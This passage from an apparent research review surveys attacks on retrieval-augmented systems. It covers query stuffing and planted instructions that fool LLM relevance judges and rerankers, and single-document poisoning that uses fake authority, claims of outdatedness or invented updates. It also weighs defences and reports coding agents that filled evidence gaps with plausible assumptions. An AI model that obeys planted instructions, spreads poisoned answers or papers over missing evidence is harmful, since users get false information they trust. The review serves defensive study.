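The model probably explains most of the difference, since GPT-4o did well in both studies and the 26% figure is for the older GPT-4. The passages differed too. Alaofi and colleagues took their real passages from search results for the same query, so they were at least near the subject, while Tamber and Lin drew theirs from 8.4 million passages on any subject. Mean absolute error also includes a rise from 0 to 1, which Tamber and Lin's measure excludes.

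Tamber and Lin also found that inserting the query can work when a passage is already close to the subject. Adding the query to the start of passages that GPT-4o had rated 2 raised the score to 3 in 46% of cases. Insertion can also work when queries are phrased as claims, such as those in SciFact. When random passages had a SciFact claim inserted, Llama rated 25.3% of them 2 or higher, perhaps because the claim itself reads like an answer.

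Both judges were much more vulnerable to the reverse manipulation, which adds unrelated sentences to a relevant passage. When one random sentence was added at the start, GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of passages a 3 and 97.9% at least a 2. A 2 is the correct score for an answer buried in other material, so the second figure overstates the problem. But a system that keeps everything rated 2 or higher would still pass the extra sentence to the generator along with the answer.

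Adding a second random sentence didn't lower GPT-4o's scores. When GPT-4o had also written the original passages, at about 200 words each, every altered passage scored a 3. The scores seem to depend mostly on whether a passage contains an answer, and little on the text around it. Tamber and Lin inserted random or hateful sentences but did not test false answers, which would probably stand out less.

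Small dedicated rerankers were easier to fool with query words than the two judges. MonoT5-base, for example, ranked 26.6% of random passages in its top five out of 100 when they opened with the query, and 61.2% when they contained it three times.

Query insertion also works in other languages. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted queries into passages in eight languages, including English, and measured how often two open models called a passage relevant when human assessors had not. The insertions raised this false-positive rate from 22% to 25–31% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 30–38% for Qwen3-32B. The paper elsewhere gives the starting rates as 19% and 23%, so differences of a few points mean little. With GPT-OSS-20B, a query in Vietnamese or Russian had at least as much effect as one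 in English, and a filter that looks for the user's exact words would miss the translated queries.

### Instructions addressed to the model

Whether a pointwise judge follows a planted instruction depends heavily on the wording and the language. Alaofi and colleagues tried a mild version, a sentence before each passage stating that it was relevant, and most of the large models still gave random-word passages a 0. Vo and colleagues used more forceful instructions, and the false-positive rate for GPT-OSS reached 69% in English and 38% in Russian but stayed at 18% in Swahili.

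Rankers that compare documents have proved easier to manipulate. Qian and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction. The first gives the model a different task for which the attacker's document is the right choice, while the second keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance to favour that document. They added each instruction to a passage that had ranked below another and ran up to 4,096 trials per setting, using groups of four passages for setwise and listwise ranking. On the 2019 TREC queries, redefining relevance put the altered passage first in more than 99.8% of trials with GPT-4.1-mini under all three comparative schemes.

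In February 2026, Yin and colleagues repeated these tests and extended them to more model families. The table below shows how often the attack succeeded when the instruction that redefines relevance was placed at the end of the passage. The last column shows nDCG@10 before and during the attack in a separate test, in which the model reranked 100 passages per query by the setwise scheme and every irrelevant passage contained the instruction. nDCG@10 measures ranking quality and equals 1 when the top ten results are in the best possible order.

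| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 3% | 5% | No valid output | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 71% | 18% | 0.62 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 84% | 38% | 0.72 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 96% | 97% | 0.72 → 0.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38% | 39% | 30% | 0.67 → 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 91% | 99% | 0.72 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.73 → 0.10 |
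| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

BM25, which supplied the 100 passages, scored 0.51 without a reranker. Under attack, every reranker in the table except Flan-T5 produced worse results than BM25 alone.

Flan-T5 has an older encoder-decoder design, which reads the whole input in both directions before writing anything, while the other models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this difference, along with Flan-T5's training, makes it less sensitive to instructions late in the prompt, but they did not test this. Flan-T5 may also follow instructions less readily in general, since it could not produce a valid listwise ranking even without an attack. It is still a practical choice for setwise ranking, where its quality score of 0.69 was close to the study's best clean score of 0.75. MonoT5, the reranker that repeated query words fooled so easily, comes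 from the same family of designs, so resistance to instructions evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to keyword stuffing.

Small models can be vulnerable despite their low figures in the pairwise column. Qwen3-1.7B resisted the instruction that redefines relevance, but the instruction that replaces the task succeeded 99.6% of the time. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word, was about as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size. Neither study tested pointwise ranking.

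Larger models were generally more vulnerable in these tests, probably because they follow instructions better. Qian and colleagues saw the opposite in a small trial with full web pages. They took the top ten Google results for each of ten queries and added an instruction to the page the model had ranked last. Across 11 versions of the ranking prompt, the page moved an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B but only 0.75 to 2.25 with Llama-3-70B. Ten queries are too few to overturn the main result, but they suggest that success rates on short passages may not carry over to whole pages.

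The collapse in ranking quality also requires an unusually powerful attacker, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker would need to know which of the 100 passages were irrelevant and be able to edit every irrelevant one. The success rates in the middle columns assume the attacker alters only one passage, which is much closer to what the Tarnwick attacker could do.

Explicit instructions are easy for a person to spot, so some attackers use text that reads like an ordinary description. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) used white-box access to a model to choose about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) to add to a product listing, balancing their effect on the ranking against how fluently they read. A product in a shuffled list of ten would average rank 5.5 by chance, which is the paper's baseline. With the added text, the average ranged from 2.4 to 5.3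 across four small open models and three product types. Text built for Llama-3.1 8B worked about equally well on the other three models. On GPT-5.1, the average rank was 5.76, slightly worse than the baseline, so the text did not promote the product, although Xing and colleagues call this result partial effectiveness.

### Attacks across the whole pipeline

All these tests give the altered document directly to the ranker or judge. In a real system, the same edit can make the document harder to retrieve. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the team that ran the replication, measured this in product search. Qwen3-8B was both the reranker and the generator. The reranker read ten products and passed five to the generator, which recommended three. The attacker altered a product the reranker had ranked tenth.

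A successful attack has to clear every stage, so its success rate is a product:

P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(in top five | retrieved) × P(recommended | in top five)

For a fixed instruction with BM25 as the retriever, this comes to 0.505 × 0.307 × 0.774, or 12%. The same instruction worked 41% of the time when the researchers skipped retrieval and gave the generator the original product set with the altered listing swapped in. About half the altered listings dropped out at the first stage because the added text weakened their match with the query.

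The next table averages the results for BM25 and an embedding retriever. "Token-optimised text" covers three attacks, including the one by Xing and colleagues. For the other two rows, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the added text in response to the target system's output.

| Added text | Retrieved | In the top five | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% |
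| Token-optimised text | 71–77% | 2–5% | 2% or less |
| Model-written reviews | 92% | 61% | 47% |
| Model-written reasoning | 95% | 68% | 54% |

The most successful text repeated the user's query several times, which helped it with both the retriever and the ranker. It was the only attack that did better in the full pipeline than without the retrieval step. These results come from one model and one kind of search, and the product listings had only titles and descriptions, without ratings or sales figures. They still suggest that an attacker gains more from fluent, on-topic text than from commands or odd strings of words.

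### Defences and their cost

One option is to warn the judge. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o not to give a 3 to passages with random or unrelated content, and to give a 0 to those with irrelevant harmful content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with inserted random sentences that got a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. But 89.5% still got at least a 2, so a system that accepts passages scored 2 or higher would hardly benefit. The warning also made the judge agree less with human assessors on ordinary passages, raising its mean absolute error from 0.56 to 0.64.

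A classifier can screen documents before they reach the judge. Tamber and Lin trained one on passages with random sentences inserted. On most collections, it missed about 1% or less of these passages and wrongly flagged 0.3–3.2% of clean ones, but it missed 8.9% on a collection of COVID-19 research. A second classifier, trained on hateful insertions, missed 12–26% of passages with random insertions and wrongly flagged 12.6% of clean posts about personal finance, possibly because those posts contain coarse language.

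Ready-made detectors for planted instructions recognize a narrower range of attacks. Yin and colleagues found that Meta's Prompt Guard caught most of the fixed instructions in their product listings but almost none of the model-written text, which was the kind that worked. After they retrained it on examples from 104 queries, it detected all seven attacks well. But in a realistic mix of nine clean documents for every altered one, about 29% of the documents it flagged were clean. The training examples also came from the same seven attacks as the test, so the result does not show how well the detector would handle a new attack.

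Vo and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete planted text before the judge reads the passage. It removed instructions in every language and brought false positives close to their usual level, but it left most inserted queries in place because it did not classify them as attacks. Telling it to look for queries fixed this, though it still missed some reworded ones. Irrelevant text written to resemble a natural passage was even harder to filter out, and Qwen's false-positive rate stayed as high as 35% with the filter on. When a passage contained no obvious attack, the filter sometimes deleted or changed legitimate text, which could remove evidence that a later check needs.

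## What sufficiency and confidence checks do with false but complete evidence

Suppose the planted pages have passed the retriever and the reranker. The archive's history of Tarnwick Instruments is no longer in the results, and the remaining text clearly and consistently gives 1974 as the founding year. The next checks compare the documents with the question, the answer with the documents, or the model's answers with each other, but none of them compares anything with the registration papers.

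### Whether the documents contain an answer

Under the definition from Joren and colleagues, a context can be sufficient even if the answer it contains is false. Newer sufficiency checks, which some systems call answerability checks, work similarly. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that searches in rounds, a judge model decides after each round whether the retrieved text is enough and lists what is missing. It is instructed to rely only on that text, even if it could answer from its training. This rule makes sense for finding gaps, since a judge that filled them from its training would approve poor evidence. But the judge would also have to ignore Tarnwick's real founding year if it had learned it in training. The instructions ask for support for a correct answer, but the judge can use only the retrieved text to assess correctness.

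*Knowing What's Missing* (2025) splits the sufficiency check into two steps. The first names the information that the documents seem to lack, and the second looks for it in the text. If the second step finds it, the context counts as sufficient. This fixes the problem that a model can call the same context sufficient in one run and insufficient in the next. For the Tarnwick question, the first step would name the founding year, which the planted page supplies.

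Systems can also improve by judging the documents as a set. *SURE-RAG* (2026) warns against two shortcuts that score passages one by one. A system that relies on its strongest passage will answer too readily when that passage looks supportive but a necessary step is missing. A system that averages the scores can overlook a passage that refutes the answer when several others are neutral. Judging the whole set should help, but only if it still includes the archive's page.

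The usual tests of these checks would not expose the problem, because they measure only how well a check finds gaps in the evidence. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes two ways of building examples with insufficient evidence: deleting the passages that support the answer, or pairing a passage with a related question that it cannot answer. Neither method produces a context that is complete and false. Such tests can also contain giveaways. On one reading test, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable from unrelated questions almost perfectly (0.993), but it scored only 0.573 on unanswerable questions that people had written about each passage.

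Knowledge graphs, which store facts as short statements linking two things, let researchers test the effects of missing and false facts separately. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied two checks that run outside the language model. A derivability check tests whether an answer follows from the selected facts, and a consistency check tests whether any of those facts conflict. The derivability check caught the gap when the researchers deleted a necessary fact, because no answer followed. But when they replaced a necessary fact in the graph with a false one and the system selected it, the false fact almost always passed both checks.

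The consistency check failed because it needs a second route between the same two entities. If one fact makes Ann the parent of Mary and another makes Mary the sister of Ann, the check can detect the conflict. It caught 83–100% of the contradictions that the researchers added, but they had designed most of those to have a second route. In the compact contexts that the system built for two sets of human-written questions, only 2.5% of the facts linking named entities had a second route. Larger contexts often contain second routes, so trimming the evidence to what answers the question also removes material that could expose a false fact.

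### Swapping the answer in a genuine passage

Many systems have no separate check and simply tell the generator to abstain if the context is inadequate. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small open models: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The questions were 500 from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, and each came with five passages in four versions:

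- **Supportive:** all five places hold genuine passages that contain the answer, with repeats where there are too few.
- **Degraded:** three places hold such passages and two hold similar passages without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages are similar but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one genuine passage has its answer swapped for a false one of the same type, and the other four lack the answer.

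One misleading passage, for example, dates Mount Etna's last eruption to 1997 instead of 2017. A model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two.

Setiawan compared five policies. The first three are instructions: one doesn't mention abstaining, one tells the model to abstain if the context lacks enough information, and one tells it to reason about sufficiency before deciding. The other two also ask the model for an answer from memory. If the model is confident in that answer, one policy abstains when the answer from memory differs from the one based on the passages, and the other abstains when a second model finds that any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

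The table gives the average abstention rate across the three models and two question sets. The last two columns cover only the 532 questions for which Setiawan's software could make a clean swap.

| Policy | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 8% | 9% | 94% | 42% |
| Abstain if insufficient | 21% | 21% | Over 99% | 58% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 22% | 24% | 100% | 62% |
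| Compare with the answer from memory | 67% | 67% | Over 99% | 87% |
| Check passages against memory | 45% | 59% | Over 99% | 86% |

When explicitly told to abstain, the models almost never answered if the evidence lacked the answer, but they answered 41.6% of the questions when the evidence contained a swapped answer. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were right. Llama did worst on Natural Questions, where it answered none of the questions with missing evidence and 74.3% of those with misleading evidence. Having the models reason about sufficiency before answering barely helped, which is unsurprising because the misleading context does contain an answer.

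The models abstained on 82% of misleading HotpotQA questions on average, compared with 52% for Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that a swapped name often breaks the link between the facts that a HotpotQA question combines. A real attacker, who can write the whole page, could avoid such breaks. Setiawan also judged 13% of a sample of 200 swaps to be visibly broken, including one that replaced an empire with a brewery. The models did slightly worse when these were excluded.

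The two policies that use memory caught far more false passages, but they also made the models abstain on many questions they had answered correctly. Setiawan measured this on questions that each model had answered correctly from supportive passages when told to abstain if necessary. Comparing the model's answer from memory with its answer from the passages made the models abstain on 49.8% of these questions, and checking the passages against memory made them abstain on 31.0%. Memory is also little help with obscure subjects. Phi declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions from memory, so there was rarely a second answer to compare, and the comparison reduced its answers to misleading questions only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

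To see how much of the unnecessary abstention came from faulty recall, Setiawan ran the passage check for Llama on Natural Questions with the true answer in place of the recalled one. Unnecessary abstention on supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered barely changed, from 7.4% to 6.9%. A real system would not have the true answer, but the result suggests that the check works well when the answer it compares passages with is reliable. With degraded passages, it still abstained on 58.3% of the questions it should have answered, perhaps because it treated passages without the answer as contradictions.

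Setiawan tested only small models. The three instruction-only policies also included an instruction to answer using only the context, which discourages the models from using any other knowledge.

### When a model corrects its evidence

Changing a model's instructions can make it much harder to fool. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran five existing kinds of attack against GPT-4o mini, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek R1 on Natural Questions, changing only the system's standing instructions. When the instructions asked only for a short answer, the attacks succeeded 77% of the time on average across the 15 combinations of attack and model. When they told the model to check the context for false information and to use real-world knowledge, the average fell to 27%. On its own, the instruction to check for false information lowered the average to 39%, and the instruction to use real-world knowledge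 lowered it to 43%. The paper's summary gives a larger drop for the two combined, from 82.3% to 22.3%.

Planted text that reaches the generator does not always determine the answer, and some published success rates depend on instructions that discourage scrutiny. Against the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, the combined instructions cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 44% with GPT-4o mini and from 81% to 24% with DeepSeek R1. Dai and colleagues also show that an attacker who can tamper with the retriever can suppress the generator's self-correction with an attack they call DisarmRAG.

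A model can correct false evidence only if it has other information to check it against. Natural Questions is built on Wikipedia, which is heavily represented in training data, so models often have a conflicting answer in memory. A model with no training data on Tarnwick Instruments has no basis for rejecting 1974. The same is true of claims about a company's internal files or this morning's news. But a model that relies too heavily on its memory will also reject documents that are true but new.

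### Confidence and repeated answers

Confidence thresholds assume that a model is less sure when it is wrong. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested that assumption with Llama-3.1-8B and multi-step questions. Each question came with five documents from Wikipedia. In the poisoned version, planted documents made by the PoisonedRAG method replaced two of the five. The researchers measured the model's average confidence in the words of its answer:

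P_mean = (1/T) Σ P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, X), for t = 1 … T

Here X is the retrieved text, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and P is the probability the model assigned to each token yₜ given X and the answer so far. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, P_mean would be 0.9.

Average confidence was higher with the poisoned documents than with the clean ones, and it varied less. Ren and colleagues call this "blind confidence". They also sampled ten answers per question, and the answers were more alike when the documents were poisoned. Because of these results, they based their detector on the model's attention to each document instead of its output.

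The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of falsehood. The clean contexts were whatever the search returned, and for multi-step questions some of them must have lacked part of the evidence, while the planted documents stated an answer outright. Some of the extra confidence may therefore come from how plainly the text answers the question, and truthful documents written the same way might have produced it too. Even so, a confidence cutoff low enough to accept most clean answers would also accept most of the poisoned ones.

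Ten matching answers also aren't ten separate pieces of evidence, because they all come from one model reading one set of documents. Their agreement shows how firmly the documents point to an answer. If every document gives 1974, the model will probably write 1974 each time, so agreement will be strongest when the attacker has been most thorough.

Users see the wording of an answer instead of its probabilities, and the wording can change too. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. Yigit-Sert labelled the tone of each answer by hand, giving 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive, and defined confidence inflation as

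CI(c) = average tone of wrong answers in context c − average tone of wrong answers in the clean context

The calculation covers only questions the model had answered correctly without documents. When all three passages were false, confidence inflation was 1.61 for GPT-4o and 1.59 for Llama. With one false passage, it was 1.17 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama.

Those shifts are very large for a scale that stops at 2, and they mean that wrong answers in the clean context averaged about 0.4 at most for tone, so most were hedged. In many cases the model probably replied that the passages didn't settle the question, since nobody had checked that the clean passages contained the answer. The measure therefore seems to reflect a change from cautious failures to firm false statements. That change is bad for users, but it doesn't show that a model became surer of the same mistake.

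The error rates support this reading. GPT-4o could answer 74 questions from memory, but it got 38% of them wrong with clean passages and 57% wrong with three false ones. For Llama, the rates were 42% and 56%. Retrieval therefore led to many errors even when the passages were clean, and false passages led to more. Because there were only 100 questions and only one person labelled the tone, the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

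### When the right answer counts as an error

A groundedness check can penalise a model for resisting a planted page, because it does not test whether the documents are true. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) introduces a benchmark that applies this kind of check to each step of a model's reasoning. A step counts as faithful if the documents support every claim in it, or if the claims follow logically from the documents. The benchmark's labelled errors include using outside knowledge and contradicting an explicit statement in the text.

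These rules suit the benchmark, which measures whether a model sticks to its sources. But in a system that also tells its generator to correct false documents, the groundedness check may reject a corrected date. The user at least doesn't get the false date if the system then abstains, but if it tries again, the second attempt may give the false date, 1974, and pass.

Even with genuine documents, an AI system can reach a correct answer through unfaithful reasoning. In Pham and colleagues' test set, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step reached the correct answer. The set contains only 437 traces, which the researchers chose because automatic judges had disagreed about them, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

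### How a check can concentrate poisoned answers

A check that works well on ordinary failures can increase the proportion of poisoned answers among those it lets through. For example, a hypothetical system receives 1,000 questions, 100 of which have planted evidence. Of the other 900, 540 have sufficient evidence and 360 do not.

| Evidence | Questions | Share that passes | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
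| Clean and sufficient | 540 | 90% | 486 |
| Clean but insufficient | 360 | 10% | 36 |
| Poisoned | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 617 |

Poisoned cases make up 10% of all questions but 95 of the 617 answered, or about 15%. The number of poisoned cases has actually fallen slightly, from 100 to 95. Their share has risen because the check removed far more of the clean cases. In general,

share of answers that are poisoned = πp / (πp + (1 − π)c)

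where π is the share of questions with planted evidence, p is the share of poisoned cases that pass and c is the share of clean cases that pass. Here c is 522 out of 900, or 58%, and p is 95%. The share of poisoned answers rises whenever p is greater than c. Getting better at finding gaps can make this worse. If the check rejected all 360 insufficient cases and nothing else changed, 95 of 581 answers would be poisoned, or about 16%.

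The check would still look like a success to a developer who tracked only accuracy. Suppose the system is right whenever it has clean, sufficient evidence and wrong otherwise. Without the check, it gets 540 of 1,000 questions right, or 54%. With the check, it answers 617 and gets 486 right, or 79%. Users might reasonably come to trust the answers more, but the attacker's share of the wrong answers rises from 100 of 460 (22%) to 95 of 131 (73%).

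The result depends on the pass rates, and measured rates can give a lower poisoned share of answers than the invented ones. With Setiawan's average rates for the explicit instruction to abstain, the share in this example would be about 9%, slightly lower than at the start, because the models abstained on more than half of the misleading questions. With the rates for Llama on Natural Questions, it would be about 13%. Setiawan's false passages were automatic edits, so a more careful attacker might get a higher pass rate.

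In the invented example, the check still improves the system's accuracy. It would lower accuracy only if wrong answers passed more often than right ones, which at these pass rates would require more than 16 poisoned cases for every clean case with insufficient evidence. An attacker who can manipulate the confidence score directly needs far fewer poisoned cases.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, using models that answer questions about images. They tried to lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. They changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 and accepted only changes that left the model's answer exactly as it was. They set a confidence threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images and kept it fixed during the attack.

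In the worst case, the altered images got 84.8% of the previously rejected wrong answers past the threshold. The researchers tested four models on three question sets and adjusted the results for each model's normal error rate. In 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the answers that passed the threshold were less accurate than if the system had answered every question, when the attack targeted a different confidence signal from the one the threshold used. This happened in all 12 combinations when the attack targeted the threshold's own signal.

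Much of this doesn't carry over to planted documents. The image attacker used the model's internals to calculate tiny pixel changes separately for each image, and the altered images didn't work well on other models. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, and someone who plants documents usually has no access to the model's internals. The image attack also changed only the model's confidence, while a planted document typically changes its answer too.

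The principle that a threshold is only as good as the score's ranking of answers does carry over. If false answers score higher than true ones, raising the threshold removes the true ones first. Ren and colleagues' measurements suggest that planted documents can push scores in that direction without access to the model, though they do not show the near-complete reversal seen with images.

Having a second model judge the answer helped with images, but only when the attacker had no access to the second model. The second model scored 0.66 at telling right answers from wrong ones on clean images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.57 on images altered to fool the first model. Its score fell to 0.29 when the attacker could use its internals. A second model may offer even less protection against a planted document, because a plausible false page can mislead any model that relies on it.

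### Agents that stop too soon

An agent can also accept a false claim before it has properly looked at any evidence. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, gave agents one tool that returns short search snippets and another that opens the full passage. With reasoning effort set to minimal, GPT-5-mini answered without opening any passage on 215 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, 261 of 1,000 from the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA set, and 617 of 1,000 from the harder MuSiQue set. An attacker may need only a convincing snippet to mislead an agent like this.

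Roh and Han's remedy, READ-GATE, is a rule in the software around the agent that rejects any answer until the agent has opened at least one passage. Accuracy rose by 14.9–19.9 percentage points on the questions where the agent had skipped reading, and by 3.2–9.4 points across all questions. Instructing the agent to read reduced the skipping but didn't bring the same gain in accuracy.

The rule doesn't always help. With reasoning effort set to medium, the agent read more reliably even without it. In samples of 100 questions at that setting, the rule made no difference to accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 on MuSiQue. In all eight 2WikiMultiHopQA cases where the agent answered correctly only without the rule, it had used up its allowance of steps with the rule in place. More hidden reasoning isn't a dependable alternative. When the researchers gave Gemini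 2.5 Flash a budget for thinking before it acted, the rate at which it skipped reading rose on all three question sets, by 5.7 to 42.6 points.

These experiments involved no attacker. When forced to read, the agent usually opened the top-ranked passage. On the two question sets where the researchers could check, 94% of forced reads opened a passage with genuine supporting evidence. If a planted page ranked first, the same rule would make the agent read that page in full. The agent can satisfy the rule by opening one passage, so it doesn't have to look for a second source.

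Newer agents also tend to settle too early. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, update the user documentation of open-source software. An audit of 1,267 submissions found that in 33.1% the agents had missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, they had stopped at the first page that seemed to need editing and missed others. Updating documentation differs from answering a question about Tarnwick, and nobody was trying to mislead these agents. But an agent with the same habit would stop at a planted page that gave 1974, even if one more search would have found the archive's page.

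## Making a single planted document persuasive

The attacker in *PoisonedRAG*'s main tests plants five pages, as many as the system retrieves. An attacker who can plant only one leaves room for four other pages, and one of them may give the true answer.

*One Shot Dominance* (2025), which introduces the AuthChain attack, describes the obstacles a single planted document faces. Models tend to give the answer that several retrieved documents repeat and favour answers that match what they learned in training. Copying the question into the page, as *PoisonedRAG* does, also makes the text look unnatural. Across six models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, a single PoisonedRAG document produced the false answer for 45–60% of questions on average, depending on the question set.

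Often, few of the four other pages retrieved with a planted document support the right answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted how many of the top five documents supported the right answer to each of 50 questions from Natural Questions. For most questions, fewer than three did.

Genuine documents offer less protection when the false ones seem authoritative and recent. The AuthChain researchers took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and made false documents by replacing the answers in genuine ones. Three GPT models gave the false answer 32% of the time on average when half of the documents were genuine, and 9% when three quarters were. After the researchers added an institution's backing and a recent date to the false documents, those rates rose to 61% and 45%. For GPT-4o, with three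 quarters of the documents genuine, the additions raised the rate from 2.5% to 46.1%.

### Authority and a complete chain of evidence

AuthChain uses a single document that covers every person, place and relationship in the question, so it answers the whole question by itself, while genuine pages may each answer only part. The document also names an official-sounding source with a recent date, which is meant to make the model rely on the document over its older training.

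With Contriever as the retriever and five documents per question, the attack succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of MS MARCO and 78% of Natural Questions, averaged over the six models. The average across all three sets was 82%, compared with 54% for a single PoisonedRAG document. Each feature alone reached about 64%, but the retriever returned the authority-only text for just 65% of Natural Questions, so some of that text's failures were due to retrieval rather than persuasion.

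The researchers tried two defences. InstructRAG, which has the generator explain how the documents support its answer, cut the attack's average success rate to 42%. AstuteRAG, which has the model write down what it already knows about the question and then reconciles that with the retrieved documents, cut it to 33%. Like other checks against the model's memory, AstuteRAG helps little with obscure subjects such as Tarnwick.

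Three rounds of related dialogue before the question also lowered AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5, from 74–90% to 54–61%. The researchers suspect that the dialogue sometimes contained support for the right answer.

### Calling the other sources outdated

A planted page can also discredit the pages that contradict it. In CorruptRAG, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, the attacker writes a page that mentions the true answer, dismisses it as something many outdated sources repeat, and claims that the latest data confirm the false one. This exploits models' tendency to favor recent information. The attacker needs no evidence that anything has changed, and the model gives contradicting pages less weight because the planted page explains why they disagree.

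Two versions of CorruptRAG, one built from a fixed template and one reworded by a language model, succeeded on 84–98% of questions across four GPT models and the same three question sets. A single document from PoisonedRAG's black-box version succeeded on 52–83%. CorruptRAG worked about as well when the system read 30 documents as when it read five, so retrieving more genuine pages did not protect against it.

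Deliberately adding correct documents helped the most. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rates of the two versions from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%, and that of PoisonedRAG's single document from 69% to 14%. A real system would not know which documents were correct, so the two versions would probably succeed more often against it. Asking a language model to detect the attack was nearly useless. The model flagged only 10% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones, although it caught 95% of documents that contained open commands to the model.

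### False updates built on true facts

Some systems have a step for resolving conflicts between documents, or between documents and the model's memory. This step should catch a page that simply contradicts everything else. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed to get past this step by presenting the false answer as a recent change.

The attacker first asks a public language model for facts about the question, as a stand-in for what the target system probably knows or will retrieve. The planted page accepts these facts and adds an invented event. Wang and colleagues state three conditions for the event:

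F ∪ {e} ⊭ ⊥,  F ∪ {e} ⊨ ỹ,  e ⊨ ¬y*

Here F is the set of facts, e is the invented event, ỹ is the false answer, and y* is the true one. ⊨ means "implies" and ⊥ is a contradiction. The event must be consistent with the facts, imply the false answer when combined with them, and rule out the true answer by itself.

One test question asked which basketball player has won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Kareem Abdul-Jabbar has six and Michael Jordan has five. The planted page described an invented 2024 review that gave Abdul-Jabbar's 1977 award to Jordan. Taken literally, this contradicts the record, because it leaves Abdul-Jabbar with five awards and Jordan with six. The page passes the system's check because the system can treat the old total as correct until 2024. A language model rated how far planted pages conflicted with known facts, from 0 (no conflict) to 3 (direct contradiction).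 PURPOSE's pages averaged 1.1–1.3 and PoisonedRAG's averaged 2.6–2.9.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on simple RAG and on three systems that resolve conflicts: AstuteRAG, FaithfulRAG and MADAM-RAG. FaithfulRAG checks retrieved text against the model's own knowledge fact by fact. MADAM-RAG assigns an agent to each document, has the agents debate over several rounds, then combines their answers. The table averages results over three question sets and five models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-Plus. A response that treats both the true and the false answer as plausible counts as accurate and is also included in the last column.

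| System | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Only the false answer | False answer, alone or alongside the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | 77% | 22% | 74% | 76% |
| AstuteRAG | 89% | 61% | 36% | 38% |
| FaithfulRAG | 74% | 19% | 78% | 79% |
| MADAM-RAG | 59% | 54% | 18% | 33% |

FaithfulRAG gave no protection. In the basketball example, it listed the correct totals, read the invented review and reported no conflict. Attacks succeeded least often against MADAM-RAG, but it performed poorly even without an attack, answering only 34–41% of questions correctly with GPT-5.2. AstuteRAG kept the most accuracy on average, but the false answer appeared in 14% of its responses with GPT-5.2 and 72% with Llama-3.3-70B.

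The strongest competing attack in the main comparison came from *The RAG Paradox* and presents the true answer as outdated. By the count in the last column, it scored 71% on simple RAG, 24% on AstuteRAG, 72% on FaithfulRAG and 25% on MADAM-RAG. PURPOSE's extra work therefore helped mainly against systems that compared the evidence with something else.

Wang and colleagues also ran the reworded version of CorruptRAG, a cruder attack than PURPOSE that sometimes did better. With GPT-5.2, it beat PURPOSE on simple RAG (90–91% against 59–84%) and on AstuteRAG (15–49% against 8–23%). With Llama-3.3-70B, PURPOSE did much better on AstuteRAG (69–77% against 36–51%).

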